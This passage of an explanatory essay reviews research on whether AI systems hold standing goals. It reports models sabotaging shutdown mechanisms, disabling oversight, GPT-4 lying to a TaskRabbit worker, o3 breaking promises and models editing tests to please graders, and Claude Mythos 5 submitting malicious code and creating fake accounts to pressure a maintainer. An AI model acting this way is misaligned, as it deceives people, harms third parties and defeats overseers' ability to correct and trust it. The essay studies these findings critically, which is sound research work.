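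Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and vague hypotheses. In one experiment they review, researchers told each model to achieve its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The model then discovered that its developers had a different goal and that it could disable an oversight mechanism. Some models disabled it. This is good evidence that those models could work against their overseers and would do so under those instructions. Because the researchers had supplied the goal and told the models to put it first, the result does little to show that the models had goals of their own. Summerfield and colleagues still think there are good reasons to expect that scheming could happen, which is why they want better experiments.

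Anecdotes also change as people repeat them. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), had hired a person through TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares this story with the transcripts. Researchers had instructed GPT-4 to hire a human and told it it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and dealt with TaskRabbit on its behalf. When it lost track of the job, they reminded it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but the worker could. The article first described the humans' role wrongly, and the magazine published a correction on 14 April 2026.

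GPT-4 made up the vision impairment, so the story is still evidence that it could produce a lie that helped with a task. But people had given it the task and most of the method. Correcting a few famous stories can't establish Quanta Magazine's conclusion that today's AI systems show no evidence of having developed their own goals. The magazine also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who warns that systems with access to people's bank accounts could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

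In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) list four possible causes of the same behaviour: an ambiguous instruction, a role the model is playing, a learned habit such as finishing the task, and a genuine internal goal. They argue that researchers often fail to run the controls needed to distinguish these causes. They also argue that a claim about what causes a model's behaviour needs more support than a claim about what the model does.

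Some researchers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, then check whether it gives harmful answers on other subjects. The results can depend heavily on the method. Gupta and colleagues had different AI judges score the same set of answers with slightly different cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of 6% after training on bad examples would therefore be weak evidence that the badness of the examples caused it.

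### Models that resist shutdown

The best-known evidence for a survival drive in language models comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In 2025 it gave models a series of maths problems in a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a later version of the experiment covered thirteen models, and the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

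Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models had conflicting instructions, since a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports their tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs for each version.

| Instructions to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
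|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe you and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after you have submitted your answers | 100% |

The test counted any action other than complying as a failure, including submitting answers early or looking at a file first, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of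 each of the last three versions of the test.

The last version is the best test of whether the models had a standing goal. A model whose only goal is its task has no reason to resist shutdown once it has submitted its answers, like Russell's coffee robot after its delivery. A model that valued its own survival would still have a reason to resist, but all three models complied. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate in that setting is probably below about 0.3%.

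The models may behave differently in other settings, and the researchers don't claim that their instructions would always work. A model might also comply because it recognises that it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues warn that good behaviour becomes a weaker signal as systems grow more capable, because behaving well may also be useful to a system with other aims.

A Palisade researcher responded that the team had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive, and agreed with Nanda that much of it came from something like a drive to complete the task. Palisade had also told models that the shutdown instruction took priority, but some still resisted. Google DeepMind's team found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own, so small differences in wording evidently matter.

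The Palisade researcher also argued that you can usually find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, but that finding one that produces a behaviour developers have trained against is harder. How long someone had to search therefore matters. According to the researcher, Palisade found the original result on about its second attempt.

In the comments on the reanalysis, a reader argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. An explicit instruction can outweigh that reasoning in one case, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. A co-author said that a model may resist either because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task or because training gave it a general tendency to preserve itself. The first explanation is enough to account for the results. The reader replied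 that even the first is worrying, because a more capable system would notice that staying on helps with many other tasks too.

The shutdown experiments support Russell's argument that an assigned task can give a system a reason to resist shutdown, but they provide little or no evidence that systems have a standing goal of surviving. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the task involved no significant harm and that most of the results for the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

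### Do failures point in one direction?

A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from run to run. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

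Suppose two agents repair a program, and each fails four of ten checks on every run. The first always fails the same four. Its squared bias is 0.4 and its variance is 0, so its incoherence is 0. The second fails four at random each time, so it passes each check 60% of the time. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its total error is also 0.4, but its incoherence is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6.

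Hägele and his co-authors tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Question difficulty can't fully explain this, because the share was also substantially larger in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, although their accuracy was similar. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected, which doesn't look like a settled preference.

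The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less so on the hardest ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so greater size helped them identify the target more than it helped them pursue it consistently.

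Averaging several attempts reduces variance. Averaging four runs of the second repair agent would cut its variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and its incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.27. But a robot with a jammed drill can't average four attempts, because the first may break the drill. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

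*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay from February 2026, objects that the researchers shift from this technical meaning of "incoherence" to the everyday one. The difference matters because incoherence is a ratio. If the second repair agent improved until it passed each check 90% of the time, its error would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, but its incoherence would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, even though few people would call it more of a mess. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the results equally well.

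One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error would be variance, but the critic asked why that should reassure anyone that the model wouldn't coherently pursue harmful goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would be a much better position. He expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

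The measurements are reasonable evidence that these models' mistakes on long tasks aren't mostly steps toward a fixed wrong answer. They are much weaker evidence about whether the models have standing goals. Nearly all the tasks had a right answer, and a system could answer science questions correctly while pursuing something else whenever it had the chance. The researchers also believe that the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted, and they worry that bias could come to dominate where the two don't match.

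### Telling a standing goal from its imitations

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model keeps delaying its own replacement. The following observations would help show whether it has a standing goal.

- Someone tells it plainly that the replacement takes priority over its work. If the delays stop, it had probably misread its instructions.
- It has finished its work and has nothing left to do. If it still delays the replacement, it isn't just trying to complete a task.
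- Someone removes any dramatic story from its prompt, or gives it the role of an assistant that welcomes its successor. If it was playing a role, its behaviour should change with the script.
- It faces the same situation a hundred times. Noise would delay the replacement in some runs and speed it up in others, while a goal should push in one direction and find another way when someone blocks the first.
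- It does unrelated jobs, with no sign that anyone is testing it. A standing goal should show up in many of them, even when the delays make it do the job worse.
- Researchers alter one part of its internal activity, in the spirit of the interventions that *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes. If a single change ended the delays in every job and left the assistant's other abilities intact, that would be strong evidence that it had stored a standing goal.

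## Where would an AI system's goals come from, and would they be human-like?

IBM's engineers wrote the goal of checkmate into Deep Blue, but nobody writes a goal into a language model that way. If a model has a standing goal, it acquired the goal in training. It may have learned the goal from human text, or come to pursue something because that earned reward. Or developers and customers may have kept the models that happened to have the goal. Only learning from human text gives a direct reason to expect a human-like goal.

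### Learning goals from human text

Language models learn to predict text written by people who have goals, and much of that text is also about such people. Drexler's *The Resource Frame* calls this the "mimicry channel". Models learn to reproduce the thinking of beings that value their own existence, seek power and pursue long-term goals, and they may do so whenever the context prompts it.

Suppose the training text contains 100 stories in which an AI learns that its owners will switch it off, and the AI resists in 70 of them. A model that predicts these stories well should make the AI resist about 70% of the time when it continues a new one. This forecast is not anthropomorphic, because it is based on what the model learned from the text rather than on how a person would feel in the machine's place. A forecaster could check it by training another model on text without those stories.

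The same evidence supports predictions only about contexts that resemble the stories, and gives little reason to expect a model that is sorting invoices to try to stay switched on. Drexler relies on this limit when he argues that learned patterns depend on context, and that developers can change them in ways they could not change a drive around which a whole organism is built. The shutdown experiments fit his claim about context, since a clearer instruction was often enough to end the resistance. His claim that developers can change the patterns is less certain. A pattern that appeared in nearly every context would be hard to distinguish from a standing goal, and an agent that works for weeks from its own notes may preserve the triggering context in them.

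A model that has learned from millions of writers could imitate any of them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes how training might determine which character the model adopts, citing Anthropic's "persona selection model". On this account, initial training teaches the model to write like many different people and mixtures of them. Training to follow instructions then narrows this range to a single character, the assistant.

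If that is right, comparing a model to a person can be a sensible way to predict its behavior. Suppose developers accidentally reward an assistant for faking test results. To guess what else might change, they could ask what kind of person fakes test results, and then check whether the assistant has also become less honest with customers. They would be using the comparison to choose what to check, and the check could prove them wrong.

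But the narrowing is uneven. The same essay suggests that instruction training may fix a character's helpfulness firmly and its honesty less so, and that the character can drift a long way during reinforcement learning. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme case. The small language model Qwen3.5-2B answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself or about moral dilemmas, and after each answer chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and got a different character each time. Some claimed human-like feelings, one sounded like a Party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always said that it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards it claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

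Zhong calls this a toy project, and many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, which inflates the number that claimed feelings. Commercial developers also don't let a model reward itself without criteria. But the experiment suggests that human text supplies a range of characters without determining which one will survive further training. A model can also take on a character without having the matching goals. For example, a model that calls itself a guardian angel may not try to protect anyone.

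### Working for the grader

Reinforcement learning can produce very effective behaviour in a system that has no concept of reward. For example, a program that was supposed to race a boat learned to drive it in circles and collect points instead. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses the boat to illustrate the difference between reward-hacking and reward-seeking. The boat program hacked its reward, like the model in the MONA experiments that wrote easy tests for its own code. A system seeks reward when it reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer, and the boat program never did this. A model might seek reward without hacking it if it considered cheating on a programming test, decided that the grader would probably notice, and wrote honest code instead.

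That model's code would look the same as the code of a model whose goal was to do the job. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

The researchers used another language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a fictional world. In that world the grader prefers one style of code, and some other authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither style was more correct. For example, a Python program works equally well with single or double quotation marks around text.

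The researchers used documents to convey the grader's preference rather than simply stating it in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. They included a second authority because, in early trials, models that learned of only one authority's preference inferred that others shared it. A model that wanted to please users might therefore copy the grader's style because it believed users liked it too. Giving the two authorities opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

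The measure for a style *f* is

gap = logit *R*(grader prefers *f*) − logit *R*(grader prefers the opposite)

where *R* is the share of programs that use *f*, logit *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the other authority always disagrees with the grader. Suppose a model uses single quotes in 80% of programs when the grader prefers them and the user doesn't, and in 40% when the preferences are reversed. The gap is log 4 − log 0.67, or about 1.8. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero.

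To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. But the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

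They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. If the later snapshots had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

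In the most striking test, one version of the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other version swapped these demands. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, which forced it to choose between keeping its promise and completing the task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
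|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader would reward honesty. A second task, which gave the models a reason to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

The method also detected models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. For one coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

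### Is seeking reward a standing goal?

The o3 result comes closer to showing a standing goal than the shutdown experiments. Nobody asked the late snapshot to please its grader, but it tended to do so on many tasks, even against its developer's stated wishes. However, these were mostly short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. The same model might try to please its grader when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

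It is also unclear how widespread the tendency is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. That may mean Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, but a negative result is hard to interpret. Højmark's team had to revise its documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable, and warns that a failure on a new model might come from the documents.

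Even a clear positive result doesn't show why a model seeks reward. It may value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own parameters. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, people who first looked at o3's reasoning often concluded that it only wanted reward on the current attempt at a task, and worried less as a result, but the essay itself concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

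The difference would affect what the model does outside training. A system that cares only about its score on the current task may behave badly today, but it has no reason to prevent its replacement next week. A system that seeks approval to protect a later goal might stop behaving well once no grader is watching.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests a vocabulary that leaves such questions open. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, perhaps only in some contexts. In these terms, the late snapshot has a pattern that estimates the grader's judgement and influences the snapshot's choices on many coding tasks. The experiment supports this description better than it supports the stronger claim that o3 wants approval.

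The case for reward-seeking in AI is based on how developers train these systems and on experiments with the trained systems. It doesn't depend on their resemblance to people, who also write what they think an examiner will like.

### What varied training favours

The boat example leaves open why a model would learn to think about reward when simple habits can earn it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training systems. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar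 hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts, and each attempt makes every strategy that would have succeeded 1% stronger. Each kind of task has a habit that works only on that kind, and each habit starts with a strength of 1. Working out what the grader wants starts at 0.001 but succeeds on every kind of task. If all 1,000 attempts are at the same kind of task, that task's habit and working out what the grader wants both grow about 21,000-fold, so the habit remains a thousand times stronger. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each habit is strengthened only ten times and reaches 1.1, while working out what the grader wants is strengthened all 1,000 times and reaches 21.

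But following the user's instructions also works on many kinds of task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over instruction-following. They lead to different behaviour only where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. If that happens in 5 of the 100 kinds of task, instruction-following earns reward in 950 of the 1,000 attempts and reward-seeking in all of them. If both start equally strong, reward-seeking ends up about 1.6 times as strong. Developers could reduce that advantage with better graders, or offset it by making instruction-following stronger at the start.

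A system might also do well in training by aiming at something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seekers as one type in a larger family. One type chooses whatever raises its reward on the current episode, while another cares about the return credited to each action. The essay says real systems are unlikely to have such clear-cut motives.

Drexler argues that reward need not become a system's goal. In training, a reward changes the system's parameters and isn't a benefit that the system collects. Training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. The boat fits this description well. The o3 experiments suggest that some models nevertheless learn to represent their grader and act on their estimate of what it rewards.

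### Selection for usefulness

Developers also choose which models to release and which training methods to keep, and customers choose which products to buy. Drexler's comparison with domestic animals in *The Resource Frame* applies most directly to these choices. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did, but need people to manage them. Dogs keep appealing, puppy-like features into adulthood. If AI systems develop in the same way, they should become very good at giving people what those people appear to want, without becoming better at surviving on their own.

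Drexler doesn't find this reassuring. Social media companies chose algorithms that kept people engaged, and he blames those algorithms for addiction and polarisation. The algorithms did not need aims of their own. In the same way, a system selected for pleasing people could steer many users toward approving of its answers and damage their judgement.

Boudry uses a similar comparison to question whether AI systems can really deceive anyone. A moth with a deceptive pattern on its wings understands nothing, but its genes spread when predators fall for the pattern. He argues that a language model has no such stake once it is in use, because its future copies don't depend on whether a lie succeeds. He concludes that the model only appears to deceive, although he accepts that this can be worrying enough.

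A lie need not come from self-interest. Natural selection can favour a moth whose wing pattern fools predators, and training can favour deceptive answers in a similar way. An answer that fools the grader earns reward, which makes similar answers more likely in later versions of the model. Developers may then release one of those versions because it scores well, so deceptive behaviour can spread even if the model has no interest in its own survival.

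Boudry also points out that breeders selected dogs by their visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Selecting AI systems by their behaviour is therefore nothing new, though he acknowledges that it carries some risk. The comparison is weakest where a system understands the selection process. Unlike a puppy, a reward-seeking model might behave well because it has worked out what its developers want, and selection by behaviour would favour it as much as a model that could be trusted when nobody was checking.

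### An attack on a real software project

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to trace an act to one of these sources. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were turned off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

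The institute later replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, but when researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were in a test.

The model's pursuit of its assigned task explains most of this. If the model expected malicious code and pressure on the maintainer to help it complete the task, learning that the maintainer was real would not change that expectation. The attack would do more harm to a real person, but a system that gave little weight to harm while working would continue.

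The model may also have been acting out a learned role. Hacking exercises usually have fictional targets, and a model that thought it was in one might attack because that is what players do. In that case, learning that the target was real should have made it attack less. The attack rate didn't change, which counts against this explanation unless the model disbelieved the researchers. But the model could also have been imitating a hacker who doesn't care who gets hurt. That would help explain why it answered a direct question responsibly but behaved differently during the attack.

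The incident provides little evidence of a standing goal, because it involved only one kind of job. Reward-seeking is the standing goal that would fit best, since a grader that checks only whether a hacking task succeeded would reward the attack. Researchers could test for reward-seeking with the method used on o3, by teaching two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether graders penalise attacks on real people. If the copies attacked equally often, reward-seeking would be a poor explanation.

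The lower rate among newer models may mean that they are more reluctant to hurt people, or that they are better at noticing tests and behave well when they notice one.

### Motives about outcomes and motives about actions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI systems with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward. In an essay responding to their book, Carlsmith accepts much of this but thinks it is less dangerous than they do. Their argument mainly concerns motives about long-term outcomes, such as filling the future with some particular thing. But a motive can also be about the system's own actions. For example, a system might refuse to deceive people without trying to minimize deception in the world. Such a motive may persist across every task, but it gives the system no outcome to pursue and so no reason to gather resources.

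Carlsmith wants developers to rely largely on motives of this kind, which would lead a system to reject harmful options. He argues that these motives can be strange and still be good enough. People use image classifiers that sometimes fail on pictures no human would get wrong, because the classifiers are right often enough in practice. Likewise, a system's reasons for refusing to seize power don't have to resemble human reasons, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets.

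He describes a system's incentives by four quantities: its satisfaction with the best acceptable option, its inhibition about harmful methods, its aversion to the results of failure, and its ambition for the power that success would bring. Invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose a harmful plan has an even chance of success. Success is worth 10 to the system (ambition), failure counts 4 against the plan (aversion), the method counts 5 against it (inhibition), and the best acceptable option is worth 1 (satisfaction). The plan is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 − 5 = −2, less than the acceptable option, so the system rejects it. If the system finds another method that its inhibitions don't cover, the plan's value rises to 3 and it goes ahead. But if success is worth only 2, the plan is worth −1 even with the second method, and the system rejects it. Low ambition can therefore protect people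 where inhibitions have gaps, such as the gap in the coffee robot's penalty, which stopped it from pressing a button but not from locking a door.

Carlsmith acknowledges that such gaps are a problem, and says strange motives would make it harder to predict how a system will behave in a new situation. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to restrain systems smarter than people.

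The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has described a preference that falls between the two kinds, in which an AI wants a person to keep power continuously. If the AI only wanted the person to have power eventually, its best plan might be to lock the person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it over later. That plan fails from the first day if the AI wants the person to keep power throughout. This preference still concerns the state of the world, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to take control now for the sake of a better result later.

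One objection to relying on an AI's motives about its own actions is that a successor it builds may not share them. A system that refuses to kill anyone itself might still build one that would, whereas a system that wants more people to live has a reason to give its successor the same aim. One reply is that a system that values integrity, and has instructions to pass it on, would try to do so. The objection is therefore stronger if the refusal is a narrow rule about the system's own conduct than if it is part of a broader concern for honesty and loyalty.

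Some training already aims at such broader traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a collection of realistic situations in fields such as health and education to train traits like truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They wanted to find out whether the traits would carry over to situations outside the training. If they did, a system could acquire lasting motives that people had chosen. But a reward-seeker could pass the same training by learning what graders reward in those situations, so the researchers would also have to test whether the traits persisted when the system believed its grader preferred something else.

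Human text may make such training easier. Carlsmith notes that natural selection could not have given humans a direct motive to pursue reproductive fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Early in training, a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean, so later training can use those concepts to shape its motives. A system can still understand honesty without being honest, as Claude Mythos 5's answers about its own attack suggest.

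He writes that misbehaving AI systems have so far mostly pursued goals people can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or perhaps surviving. He knows of no especially worrying case in which one turned against people to pursue a truly strange long-term goal. He still thinks current systems' motives would probably look alien if people understood them properly, and he finds some of the reasoning o3 wrote during training creepy.
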